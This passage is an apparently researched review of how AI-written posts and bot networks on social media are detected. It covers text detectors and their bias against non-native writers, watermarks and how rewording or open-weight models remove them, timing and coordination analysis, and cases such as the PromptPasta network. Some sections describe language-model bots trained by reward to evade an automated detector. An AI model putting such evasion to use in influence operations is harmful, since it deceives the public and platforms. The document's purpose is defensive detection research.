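In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested detectors on posts in the style of X about subjects such as Brexit, abortion and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Humans wrote half the posts in each test, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half from short descriptions of a topic and a stance, the detector GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time. But GPT-4o's posts were unusually easy to recognise because they were longer than real ones and full of emojis.

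The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on ordinary tweets, so that it picked up the platform's style. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49%. Even a classifier trained on this exact model's output reached only 72%, compared with 99.9% before GPT-4o's extra training. In an experiment, 250 participants correctly identified the source of 61% of posts when the AI posts came from the original model and 54% when they came from the adapted one.

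Trokhymovych and colleagues had models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They reported results as AUC, the probability that a random AI message scores higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All but one of the detectors below did best on the longest messages:

| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50–150 characters | Over 150 characters |
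|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| OSM-Det, a classifier for social media | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| The researchers' own classifier | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The classifier in the last row scored well on messages produced in the same way as those it was trained on. On individual tweets from the fox8 dataset, which it had never seen, its AUC was 0.71. OSM-Det's AUC dropped even more, from 0.999 on the dataset its developers had built to 0.62 on the fox8 tweets. Most detectors were also worse at recognising text from a large model than text from a small one, so tests on small models may overstate how well detectors work.

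Zhou and Zhan got still worse results with posts about disasters. OSM-Det flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so it barely distinguished between them. They also tested 14 combinations of other detection methods and language models, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%. The best caught 3.6% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones.

Training part of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82. But the AI posts differed from the human ones in ways that had little to do with authorship. About 11% of the AI posts contained a stray retweet mark left over from the researchers' data cleaning, and fewer had hashtags. A simple program using only seven surface features, such as hashtags, retweet marks and length, reached 0.78 when comparing original human posts with factual AI posts. On the same comparison, a classifier built on OSM-Det scored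 0.73, falling to 0.59 after the researchers removed most of those surface cues. A high score in a published test can therefore reflect how the researchers prepared the posts.

Combining many posts from one account works much better than judging a single comment. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged scores across each account's messages, and one of their classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.97 on the fox8 data with 20 messages per account. Wang and colleagues also pool scores across all of an account's posts, but they treat the result as supporting evidence alongside profile and behaviour. Pooling can't help with an account that has commented only once, and one person's posts may mix their own writing with a chatbot's. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detector to ban accounts automatically.

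### Errors on non-native writers

People who write in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which makes their text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes an influential test of seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers used ChatGPT to simplify the American essays' wording, false alarms rose sharply. The detection company Turnitin later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words (*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 2026), but almost all comments are that short.

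The error rate depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. For documents written between 2018 and 2022, which they treated as human, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%:

| Detector | Type | Human documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Likelihood-based | 0.0% |
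| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood-based | 25.2% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% |
| Log-rank | Simple token statistics | 100.0% |

A detector that flags every document has a badly chosen threshold and would presumably flag native speakers' writing too. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their figures don't measure the gap between the two groups. But they compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional native-speaking editor. Editing cut MAGE's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Both versions had the same author and content, so the detectors were reacting to style.

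These results are for essays and papers, and the rates for short election comments could be quite different. A low false-alarm rate can also simply mean that a detector rarely flags anything. Binoculars, for example, wrongly flagged almost no human writing in this study, but it also caught hardly any of the AI posts about disasters.

### Watermarks and open-weight models

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes a common design in which a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list" of possible next tokens. The model becomes slightly more likely to choose from this list. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

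Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance. A 25-token comment with the same share of green tokens would be only 1.5 standard deviations above average. Watermarks therefore also work poorly on a single short comment, though an investigator could add up the counts from many comments by one account.

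An advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on whether the writing sounds like a machine. Human text should contain green tokens only at the chance rate, so non-native writers with simple vocabulary are at no special risk of being falsely flagged. Rewording or translating the text weakens the pattern, although longer texts retain more of it, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found. A clear watermark shows which model produced the text but not who posted it.

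Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a more basic problem for watermarking. Most watermarks change how the model picks its tokens. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) explains that this suits closed models, which users reach through a company's servers. Users who download a model control how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out.

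Researchers have responded by building the pattern into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Bakshi and colleagues altered the final layer of two open models and detected at least 99% of the 200-token texts these models wrote, while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. After a different model reworded the texts, they still detected 91% of those from one open model and 79% of those from the other.

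Such marks can fade when people modify the model, often for ordinary reasons such as compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, merging it with other models or training it for new tasks (*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, 2025). Compression did little damage to the watermark that Bakshi and colleagues built. But after they trained one of the models to follow instructions, they could detect the watermark in only 70% of its answers to instructions. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark on two other models. After further training, that watermark was still detectable in 60% and 66% of texts, while detection rates for two older methods fell to between 17% and 39%.

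Bakshi and colleagues' method also can't protect models whose original weights are already public. The developer has to keep the unmarked version secret, because anyone with both versions could compare them and find the mark. Developers could add such watermarks to future releases, but an operator can keep using an older model. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a comment, since it may have come from a model that never had a mark or one whose mark has faded.

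## Finding bots by how accounts behave

A single comment is rarely long enough to show whether a machine wrote it, but the account that posted it also has a creation date, a profile, a list of followers and a history of what it did and when. Researchers can use this information to find a bot even when a person wrote its posts.

### How a detector scores an account

Ferrara recounts that early bot hunters looked for repetitive wording and for accounts that posted very often, were new, or followed far more people than followed them back. Later detectors combine many features and learn from examples how much each one matters.

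Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University, is the best-known example. Its developers released the first version in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot (Davis, Varol and colleagues, *BotOrNot*, 2016). According to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), the fourth version took an account's 200 most recent tweets, plus tweets that mentioned the account, and turned them into more than 1,000 numbers, such as the account's age or the length of its screen name. These numbers covered the account's profile, friends, network and timing, as well as the language and sentiment of its tweets. The timing features in an earlier version included the gaps between consecutive tweets, retweets and mentions (*Online Human-Bot Interactions*, 2017).

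The developers trained the classifier on accounts already labelled as bots or humans. The fourth version used 14 collections with about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans. Annotators had judged some of these accounts by eye. Other collections consisted of accounts that openly described themselves as bots, or of fake followers that researchers had bought. Nearly half the bots came from a single collection of spam accounts. The collection of political bots had only 62 accounts and the one for astroturfing had 505, so the tool had few examples of the kind of account that matters most in an election.

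The program used these examples to build a random forest, a large set of rules that each check a few features and classify the account as "bot" or "human". It combined these classifications into a score between 0 and 1. Different kinds of bot behave differently, so the fourth version used a separate forest for each kind and another for humans, then combined their results.

An account that scores 0.7 looks more bot-like than one that scores 0.3, but the score does not mean there is a 70% chance that the account is a bot. So many users misread the scores that the developers switched the website to a scale of 0 to 5 and published a separate probability. In their example, flagging only accounts that scored above 0.96 would give a precision of 90%, meaning that 90% of the flagged accounts were bots. That figure depends on an assumed share of bots on Twitter, and precision would be lower in a group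 of accounts with a smaller share.

Someone still has to choose a cut-off that suits the purpose. A platform that suspends accounts automatically needs high precision, whereas an investigator who checks every flagged account by hand can accept more false alarms.

When Yang and colleagues tested Botometer on labelled accounts held back from training, its AUC was 0.99, close to perfect. Yet it missed nearly all of the fox8 bots. The developers acknowledge that accuracy may fall for inactive accounts, languages other than English, and any account unlike the training examples. Gallwitz and Kreil go much further in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), where they argue that studies based on the tool have really investigated its false positives. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for researchers, recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the setting being studied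 and training a new classifier on them. That takes a lot of work and requires annotators who can recognise the bots.

Botometer also depended on Twitter's data. Elon Musk ended free academic access to it some time after mid-2023, as one of the tool's creators recounts (Menczer, in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*). In June 2024 the team relaunched the tool as Botometer X, an archive of scores based on data from before June 2023, according to the documentation for the *botometer* software from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. Users can get new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to the university's catalogue entry for *Botometer Pro Api*, but they would first have to obtain it from X.

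The archive therefore can't help with accounts opened for the 2024 or 2026 US elections. Its scores also come from a simplified model that is much faster but uses only profile information, not when an account posts or what it does.

### Measuring regular timing

A simple program might post every ten minutes, whereas people post when they have a moment. Researchers can measure the difference with entropy, which is low when the gaps between posts are predictable and high when they vary. To calculate it, they sort the gaps into ranges, such as under a minute or one to ten minutes, and work out the share p of gaps in each range:

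H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose an account has 20 gaps between its posts:

| Gaps between posts | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 are identical | −(1 × log₂ 1) | 0 bits |
| 16 in one range, 2 in each of two others | −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) | 0.92 bits |
| 5 in each of four ranges | −(4 × 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) | 2 bits |

The result depends on the ranges. Gaps of 9 minutes 58 seconds and 10 minutes 2 seconds differ if the researcher counts in seconds but are identical if the researcher rounds to the nearest minute.

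Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman (2011), in *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter*, applied the same formula to links. They measured the gaps between successive tweets containing each of 687 popular links from autumn 2010. For one Japanese advertisement, about 28% of the gaps were exactly 604 seconds, which suggests the tweets were scheduled. For another advertisement, almost two-thirds of the gaps were zero seconds. The gaps for news stories varied much more, with many short ones at first and longer ones as interest faded.

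However, the automated group also included articles from the technology magazine TechCrunch. Many Twitter users had signed up for a service that tweeted these stories for them, which made them seem more active than they were. Some Justin Bieber fans had likewise registered with a website that tweeted about the singer on their behalf. Low entropy was a correct sign of automation in these cases, but the accounts belonged to real people and were not part of an influence operation.

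High entropy doesn't prove that a person is posting, either. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016) found that spam bots among Singapore's Twitter users had more varied timing than humans did. *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics* (2018) compared about 19,000 accounts labelled as bots with 290,000 labelled as human and found that both groups posted in bursts separated by long silences. Gaps at multiples of five minutes were also unusually common in both groups, but much more so among the bots.

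Entropy also ignores the order of the gaps. An account that strictly alternates between 5-minute and 20-minute gaps scores 1 bit, and so does one that mixes the two at random in equal numbers. *Analyzing time series activity of Twitter political spambots* (2021) therefore adds a measure called permutation entropy, which depends on the order of longer and shorter gaps.

### Compressing a sequence of actions

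The order of an account's actions also matters. TRACE-Bot, a detector built by Wang and colleagues, converts each account's history into a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then compresses the string with zlib, a common compression program.

Compression replaces repeated material with a short instruction to copy it. A string of 200 Ps shrinks from 200 bytes to about a dozen, because the program stores little more than "P, then repeat". If an account chose among the three actions at random, its string would have no pattern, and no method could shrink such strings below about 40 bytes on average. Most people's strings compress to a length between these two. The detector uses the compressed length, and its ratio to the original length, as clues to automation.

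This measure is weaker against comment operations. The Clemson network posted only replies, so its accounts' histories would compress to almost nothing, but so would the history of a real person who uses X only to argue under politicians' posts. On a news site where readers can do little except comment, nearly everyone's string would look the same. A detector would need finer categories or would need to combine the string with timing and other features.

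### The PromptPasta network

PromptPasta is the security company Alethea's name for using a language model to write many slightly different versions of the same message. The name plays on "copypasta", text that people copy and paste around the internet. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 pro-Trump accounts on X that used the technique. They first posted shortly before the 2024 election and later praised members of Trump's administration. Most of the accounts were created on the same day as others in the network, and these dates didn't match any news event big enough to explain a rush of new users.

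The same network appeared in a larger study by the Bot Blocker Project, a research group also known as Antibot4Navalny, which counted more than 1,360 accounts. About 80% of them were created in September and October 2024, according to The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration*. The bots always left at least 10 seconds between posts, and a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute. A 35-word reply posted 10 seconds after the previous one implies 210 words a minute.

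A person could paste in prepared text this fast, but it is implausible that someone was composing replies at a keyboard. The speed is therefore good evidence that nobody was typing, but weaker evidence that no person was involved, though The Insider calls it impossible for a human user. Alethea notes that the Bot Blocker researchers suspected some human oversight. The fixed minimum gap suggests a programmed delay, and the gap, speed and creation dates together make automation much more likely than any one of them would alone.

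A rule that flagged only very active accounts would have missed most of this network. Over 90 days, Alethea's 400 accounts together averaged 390 posts a day, or about one each. They usually replied 5 to 15 minutes after the original post, an ordinary delay for a person, though some replies came within a minute.

The timing of the posts is harder to interpret. The accounts posted mainly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time, and very little at weekends. A single account that goes quiet every night looks human, because people sleep. But political enthusiasts usually keep posting at weekends, and several hundred accounts keeping office hours look more like a workplace or a scheduled program. Alethea treats the pattern as further evidence that the accounts were inauthentic.

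Some posts contradicted each other. When the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts in the network defended the decision and others attacked the administration over it. One account praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow in January and criticised her in May. Alethea suspects that the language models were following whatever was popular online instead of a fixed script. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, but Alethea did not establish who ran them.

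The Bot Blocker study put the network's total at 4.7 million views, and nearly half its posts received likes or comments. The article doesn't report how many of the likes and comments came from outside the network.

### Replies to Canadian party leaders

Investigators can search for suspicious accounts without an existing detector, as the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) did before Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025. DFRLab began with eight X accounts belonging to four parties and their leaders. According to its report, *Bot-like activity targets Canadian political parties and their leaders ahead of election* (2025), these accounts published 3,507 posts between 1 January and 17 April. The posts drew 4.2 million reposts, replies and quotes, and the researchers were able to collect 2.4 million of them.

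Those interactions came from 329,598 accounts. The researchers ranked them by measures such as number of reposts and replies, response speed, irregular posting, and language complexity. They gave extra weight to accounts opened in 2025 because someone might have created them to influence the election. This produced a list of 150 accounts, and the researchers manually inspected the profiles of those with the most unusual figures.

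DFRLab was looking for the most extreme cases and would have missed less active bots, so the 150 accounts, about 0.05% of the total, are not an estimate of how many commenters were bots. Of the 150, 65 were created in 2025, but that share partly reflects the extra weight given to new accounts. DFRLab acknowledges that some of the 150 were probably very active people.

Accounts that targeted the Liberal Party outnumbered those that targeted the Conservatives by about four to one. They flooded politicians' replies with the same images, many of which attacked the Liberal leader, Mark Carney. The accounts seem to have taken these images from sources such as the right-wing group Canada Proud and the official account of the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. One account posted the same Canada Proud graphic at least 40 times in 13 days.

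Some replies may have been AI-generated. Two accounts often posted identical text with an extra space before the punctuation. DFRLab describes the extra space as a known quirk of older language models, but people make the same mistake, so it is weak evidence on its own.

DFRLab found that a small number of accounts behaved like spam. It found no clear signs of coordination, and nothing in its analysis connects the accounts to a party or a foreign government. Some of them could belong to angry voters who spend a lot of time posting saved images.

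### Tests on accounts that use language models

TRACE-Bot combines profile information, action sequences and scores from two detectors of AI text. Most training collections predate ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues tested it on two newer ones. Fox8-23 contains the fox8 bots and an equal number of genuine accounts. BotSim-24 has 1,906 bots and 1,000 genuine users, but its bots were accounts run by language models in a simulation.

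The researchers compared it with older detectors, almost all of which did worse on BotSim-24 than on Fox8-23. A selection shows how uneven the losses were:

| Detector | Main evidence | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, actions and text | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL | Network | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and network | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| SEBot | Network | 93.4% | 60.0% |
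| Digital DNA | Compressed action sequences | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| LMBot | Text and network | 89.7% | 48.5% |

In the BotSim-24 test, a detector that flagged almost every account scored 50%, so the detectors in the bottom two rows did no better than guessing, or barely better. But one older detector, BotDGT, scored higher on BotSim-24 (84%) than on Fox8-23 (56%).

TRACE-Bot was less accurate when it used action sequences alone, correctly classifying 88% of the accounts in Fox8-23 but only 55% of those in BotSim-24. Together with the Digital DNA result, this suggests that a language model can produce a sequence of posts and replies that compresses much like a person's.

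By contrast, TRACE-Bot using only profile information matched the complete system's score on Fox8-23 and beat it on BotSim-24, reaching 99%. Wang and colleagues conclude that profiles provide a robust signal. But the profile data include the account's creation date, which could help identify the genuine accounts in Fox8-23 because they are older. In BotSim-24, the bots are simulated and the humans are real. The detector may therefore have learned to tell the datasets' sources apart, which would not help it recognise a new bot among other new accounts. The tests don't rule this out, and they covered only English-language accounts.

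### People and AI against adaptive bots

A real operator can also change tactics when a platform starts removing accounts. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues studied this problem in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), using data from a five-day experiment on an imitation social network. The experiment had 80 bots and 225 American participants, 86 of whom used the site. The bots promoted views on four subjects, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food, and had learned by trial and reward to do so while avoiding an automated detector.

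At the end of each day, participants reported accounts that they thought were bots. The researchers compared these reports with the verdicts of AI detectors, then tried combining the two:

| Who judged the accounts | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with more weight for reliable reporters | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.5% |
| The AI detector BotBuster, trained on older data | 56.4% | 60.0% | 55.8% |
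| The AI detector RFS, trained on the same older data | 49.1% | 65.0% | 47.4% |
| RFS, retrained on accounts from the experiment | 73.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| Several retrained AI detectors | 83.1% | 67.5% | 77.7% |
| Retrained AI detectors and people | 87.1% | 67.5% | 79.5% |

The mixed panel had the best precision and accuracy, but the human reports added only 4 percentage points of precision and about 2 of accuracy. Retraining helped much more, raising the accuracy of RFS by more than 24 points, which supports the advice to label accounts from the setting under study. RFS was also the detector that the bots had to avoid during the experiment, so its poor initial result is not surprising.

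La Gatta and colleagues recommend a second way of combining people and AI, for which they report an F1 score of 0.80, the highest in the study. That score can't be right, because F1 can never exceed the average of precision and recall, and they report only about 0.74 for each.

People's reports were most useful when several participants agreed. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with six of the seven accounts with four reports. Thirty-eight of the 80 bots received no reports. Participants did not get better at spotting bots over the five days, and the researchers never told them whether their reports were correct.

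The researchers gave more weight to reports from members of the human panel who were better at finding bots. They could measure this only because they knew which accounts were bots, which a real platform might not. Without this weighting, the panel's precision was 57.5%. Bots were also unusually common, which raised every method's precision. Even a detector that flagged every account had a precision of 51%.

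### Fewer posts from suspected Russian and Chinese accounts

Real operations also seem to be changing their behaviour. In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the US government contractor Two Six Technologies compared suspected pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found that they posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024. They also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. The number of active accounts for each country fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000.

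The company concludes that the operators are using AI to improve their posts, not to produce more of them. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. The typical pro-Russia account now uses six languages, up from two, probably with the help of AI translation.

These findings rest on the contractor's own method, and the full report is available only on request. Two Six used human judgement and machine learning to find accounts that shared pro-Russia or pro-China content, did not disclose any link to those governments, and were either automated or misleading about who ran them. The company reports an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%, so about one in seven flagged accounts would be a mistake, and about one in six accounts that fit the criteria would be missed. It does not claim that either government ran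 the accounts.

The method also leaves out accounts that push a single story and disappear, and those that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia or China. If an operator switched to such accounts, it would seem to have cut back. Activity could also seem to fall if the busiest accounts became more human-like and so harder to recognise. The halving is still evidence against the idea that cheap AI text has led to a flood of posts from the accounts the method covers, but it doesn't show how much covert posting there was on X as a whole.

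## Finding coordination between accounts

An operator can give every account a believable profile, a modest posting rate and a quiet period each night, but it is harder to hide that the accounts are working together. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with usernames. People on Twitter sometimes changed their usernames, but a group of accounts was unlikely to take turns using the same one by chance. In March 2017, 23 accounts took over a single username within five days. Another six accounts shared seven usernames, some pro-Trump and some anti-Trump, apparently to collect donations from both sides. Anyone who looked up one of these accounts would have seen only its current username, not the ones it had shared with other accounts.

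Tools like Botometer can also miss a group because they look for automation, and people can coordinate without software. Pacheco and colleagues compared bot scores for three sets of coordinated accounts. These accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the three sets most looked human. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues similarly argue that an account in an influence campaign may not stand out until researchers examine it alongside the rest of its group.

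Researchers can search for coordinated groups of accounts without training on labelled bots, so they can find operations unlike any seen before. But they have to guess which shared behaviour would be suspicious.

### Building a similarity network

Pacheco and colleagues assume that ordinary users act fairly independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. Their method has five main steps:

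1. Choose a behaviour, such as replying to posts or sharing images, and record which accounts did what.
2. Link each account to its actions, and give rare actions more weight than popular ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, often with cosine similarity, the measure that also compares sentence embeddings.
4. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
5. Read off the clusters. Any accounts that are still connected, directly or through other accounts, form a group for someone to inspect.

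Suppose accounts A and B both reply to posts 1, 2 and 3, while C replies to posts 1, 4 and 5. In the table, 1 means that the account replied:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B have three replies in common, so their cosine similarity is 3 / (√3 × √3) = 1. A and C have one in common, which gives 1 / (√3 × √3) = 1/3.

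But all three accounts answered post 1, so that reply doesn't distinguish them. A common way to weight an action is log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that took the action. Post 1 gets a weight of log(3/3) = 0. A and C shared only that reply, so their similarity falls to 0, while the similarity between A and B stays at 1.

In a large collection, even a popular post usually has a little weight. If 500 of 1,000 accounts had answered post 1 and only two had answered each of the others, post 1 would have a weight of about 0.7 and each of the others about 6.2. The similarity between A and C would be 0.006.

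The behaviour that researchers compare across accounts determines what coordination they can find. Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had retweeted the same messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria targeted by disinformation. One resulting cluster promoted the organisation and another attacked it. To find people hyping cryptocurrencies, they instead linked accounts that repeatedly posted within the same 30-minute periods.

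A 2020 study of the 2018 US midterm elections linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The researchers expected that an operator might use a language model to paraphrase messages but would probably keep the hashtags. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020, but the method is little help in comment sections where people don't use hashtags.

Video adds more behaviours to compare. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) adapted similarity networks to the platform because researchers had designed most existing methods for text. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) compares TikTok posts by their music, speech, video frames, descriptions and hashtags, separately and together.

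### Thresholds, fans and activists

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on how much evidence there is. Two people who each replied once, to the same obscure post, score a perfect 1. Pacheco and colleagues therefore included only accounts with at least five tweets with images, eight tweets of any kind or ten retweets, depending on the case. In cases where a link could easily be a coincidence, they then kept only the strongest 1% or 0.5% of links.

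Pacheco and colleagues chose these thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms and checked the results by examining accounts by hand. But a rule that keeps the top 1% of links will keep some even when nobody is coordinating.

Deciding how many links to keep is also hard. Hudson Smith, Ehrett and Warren point out in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) that coordinated accounts usually send a tiny share of the messages in a realistic collection. Several groups may also be operating independently, and the researcher doesn't know how many there are or how large. Most earlier work assumed a single group that produced a much larger share of the messages.

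A more principled approach is to compare two accounts' similarity with what would be expected by chance. Pacheco and colleagues suggest shuffling the links between accounts and actions many times and recalculating the similarities. If two accounts are more alike in the real data than in almost all the shuffled versions, chance is a poor explanation for their similarity.

This test would also flag a fan club as coordinated. The shuffled data represent people who act independently, whereas fans follow the same accounts, see the same posts and encourage one another to respond. Giving rare actions more weight can make the problem worse. If only 20 devoted supporters ever answer a minor candidate's posts, their replies will count heavily and they will look closely connected.

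Some of the groups that Pacheco and colleagues found show how hard it is to judge intent. On one day before the 2018 midterms, their hashtag search returned 32 groups. The largest had 404 accounts that posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president about gun deaths and called for stricter gun laws. These accounts were coordinated and their tweets automated, but people who knowingly signed up for such an app would not be inauthentic. Another group consisted of two accounts that had shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare organisation.

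In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, the method flagged 315 of 2,945 accounts for sharing the same images. They formed three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. Protesters have reasons to circulate the same images, and so does a government that wants to discredit them. An analyst can't distinguish the two from similarity scores alone, so Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting each cluster and its posts.

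Requiring accounts to match in several ways at once helps avoid some false alarms. A share button on a news site can make thousands of strangers post identical text, but they are unlikely to keep posting at the same times. The requirement helps less with activists, who may share a slogan, a target and a schedule.

### Coordinated reply attacks

In a coordinated reply attack, a group of accounts floods someone's posts with replies. The aim may be to harass or support that person, or to reach their followers. Pote, Elmas and colleagues studied the tactic in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* (2025), using 43 collections of tweets that Twitter released between October 2018 and December 2021. The tweets came from accounts that Twitter had suspended and attributed to state-backed influence operations, so the researchers had labeled data.

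These accounts sent 17.9 million replies to 15.3 million tweets by outsiders, an average of just over one reply per tweet. The researchers counted a tweet as targeted if it received at least five direct replies from accounts in the operations. Only 96,041 tweets, or 0.6%, met this condition, so the resulting detector was not designed to find most of the tweets that the operations answered. The threshold of five is arbitrary, but raising it to as high as 20 improved detection only slightly.

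Among the targeted tweets that the researchers could still access, the median tweet received eight replies from the operation's accounts, but 54 received more than 1,000. The replies came after a median delay of three hours. The targeted users had a median of 22,540 followers, and the operation usually attacked only one of each user's tweets.

The operation with the most targets supported Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, and his party. Its targets included 102 journalists, 99 state officials, 76 news organisations and 43 politicians. Earlier research found that the accounts praised Vučić and left mocking replies under opposition parties' tweets to make those parties look unpopular.

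Pote and colleagues then trained two classifiers. The first was built to detect targeted tweets, using 3,866 of them and an equal number of later tweets by the same people. The targeted tweets had more replies (a median of 31, against 22) but fewer likes (250, against 420). The most useful feature was the engagement the replies received. Replies from the operations averaged 1.28 likes and other replies averaged 0.81, perhaps because the accounts were liking one another's replies. This classifier had an AUC of 0.88, a precision of 73% and a recall of 87%.

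The second classifier looked for the accounts behind the attacks. These differed from ordinary repliers in several ways:

| Median for each group | Accounts in the operations | Ordinary repliers |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | 0.37 years | 2.08 years |
| Followers | 282 | 114 |
| Accounts followed | 380 | 292 |
| Posts, including replies and retweets | 699 | 4,406 |

The operations' accounts had posted much less than ordinary repliers, so searching for hyperactive accounts would have worked poorly. The best clue was how closely an account's replies resembled other people's replies to the same tweet. The researchers measured this with embeddings that work across 109 languages, so replies could match without sharing any words.

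The second classifier had an AUC of 0.97, a precision of 93% and a recall of 92% on data with equal numbers of operation accounts and ordinary repliers. In the full data, fewer than 1% of repliers belonged to an operation. When the researchers tested a version of the classifier on that mixture, AUC was still 0.96, but precision fell to 70% and recall to 72%. About three in ten flagged accounts were therefore ordinary repliers, at least according to Twitter's labels.

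A useful detector also has to work on campaigns it wasn't trained on, and the account classifier often did. Its F1 score was usually above 0.8 when it was trained on one campaign and tested on another, but only 0.48 to 0.76 when it was trained on the Serbian campaign.

The tweet classifier was much weaker. Pote and colleagues conclude that it can generalise, but in 27 of 30 tests of generalisation its F1 score was below 0.67, the score you would get by flagging every tweet when half are targeted. An investigator facing a new campaign would probably learn more by examining the accounts that reply to likely targets, such as prominent journalists, than by using this classifier to find targeted tweets.

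These replies all predate ChatGPT and come from operations that Twitter had already caught. Pote and colleagues could not test the classifiers on current posts because X had restricted access to its data. They warn that activists also organise replies, and that nobody should label an account as part of an influence operation without a thorough human check.

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) estimates how far posts from already identified coordinated accounts spread. In British data that traced how individual posts spread, the accounts had little influence. In retweet networks from other campaigns, the results varied widely, and several coordinated groups had at least as much estimated influence as accounts chosen for their central position in the network. These estimates come from a model of how posts pass between accounts, so they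 don't show whether the posts persuaded anyone.

### Comments on Viktor Orbán's live broadcasts

Hungary's April 2026 election is a test of how much investigators can learn from repeated comments. *CIB Analysis* (2026), by Biro, Timofte and colleagues, examined 257,667 comments from 12,558 users on 19 TikTok live sessions that the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, hosted between 18 and 29 March. It concluded that a coordinated inauthentic campaign, probably automated, had flooded the comments to crowd out real discussion.

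The main evidence of coordination is repeated text. Biro and colleagues found identical comments appearing hundreds or thousands of times during a single broadcast, which they considered far beyond ordinary political enthusiasm. Their summary, published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), does not include a threshold for suspicious repetition or the number of accounts flagged. The figure of 257,667 therefore covers all the comments they analysed, not just fake ones.

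The totals are not enough to tell whether accounts were coordinated. They average about 20 comments per user, or roughly one per user for each broadcast. That would be normal in a live chat, where people post short reactions, but a small group could still have posted thousands of times. A typical broadcast had about 13,600 comments, so a line that appeared 1,000 times would be around 7% of them.

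Genuine supporters could produce some of the repeated comments. People watching a live broadcast can copy a comment they have just seen, and one enthusiast can paste the same line many times. Party organisers may also give volunteers a text to post, so coordinated comments can come from real people.

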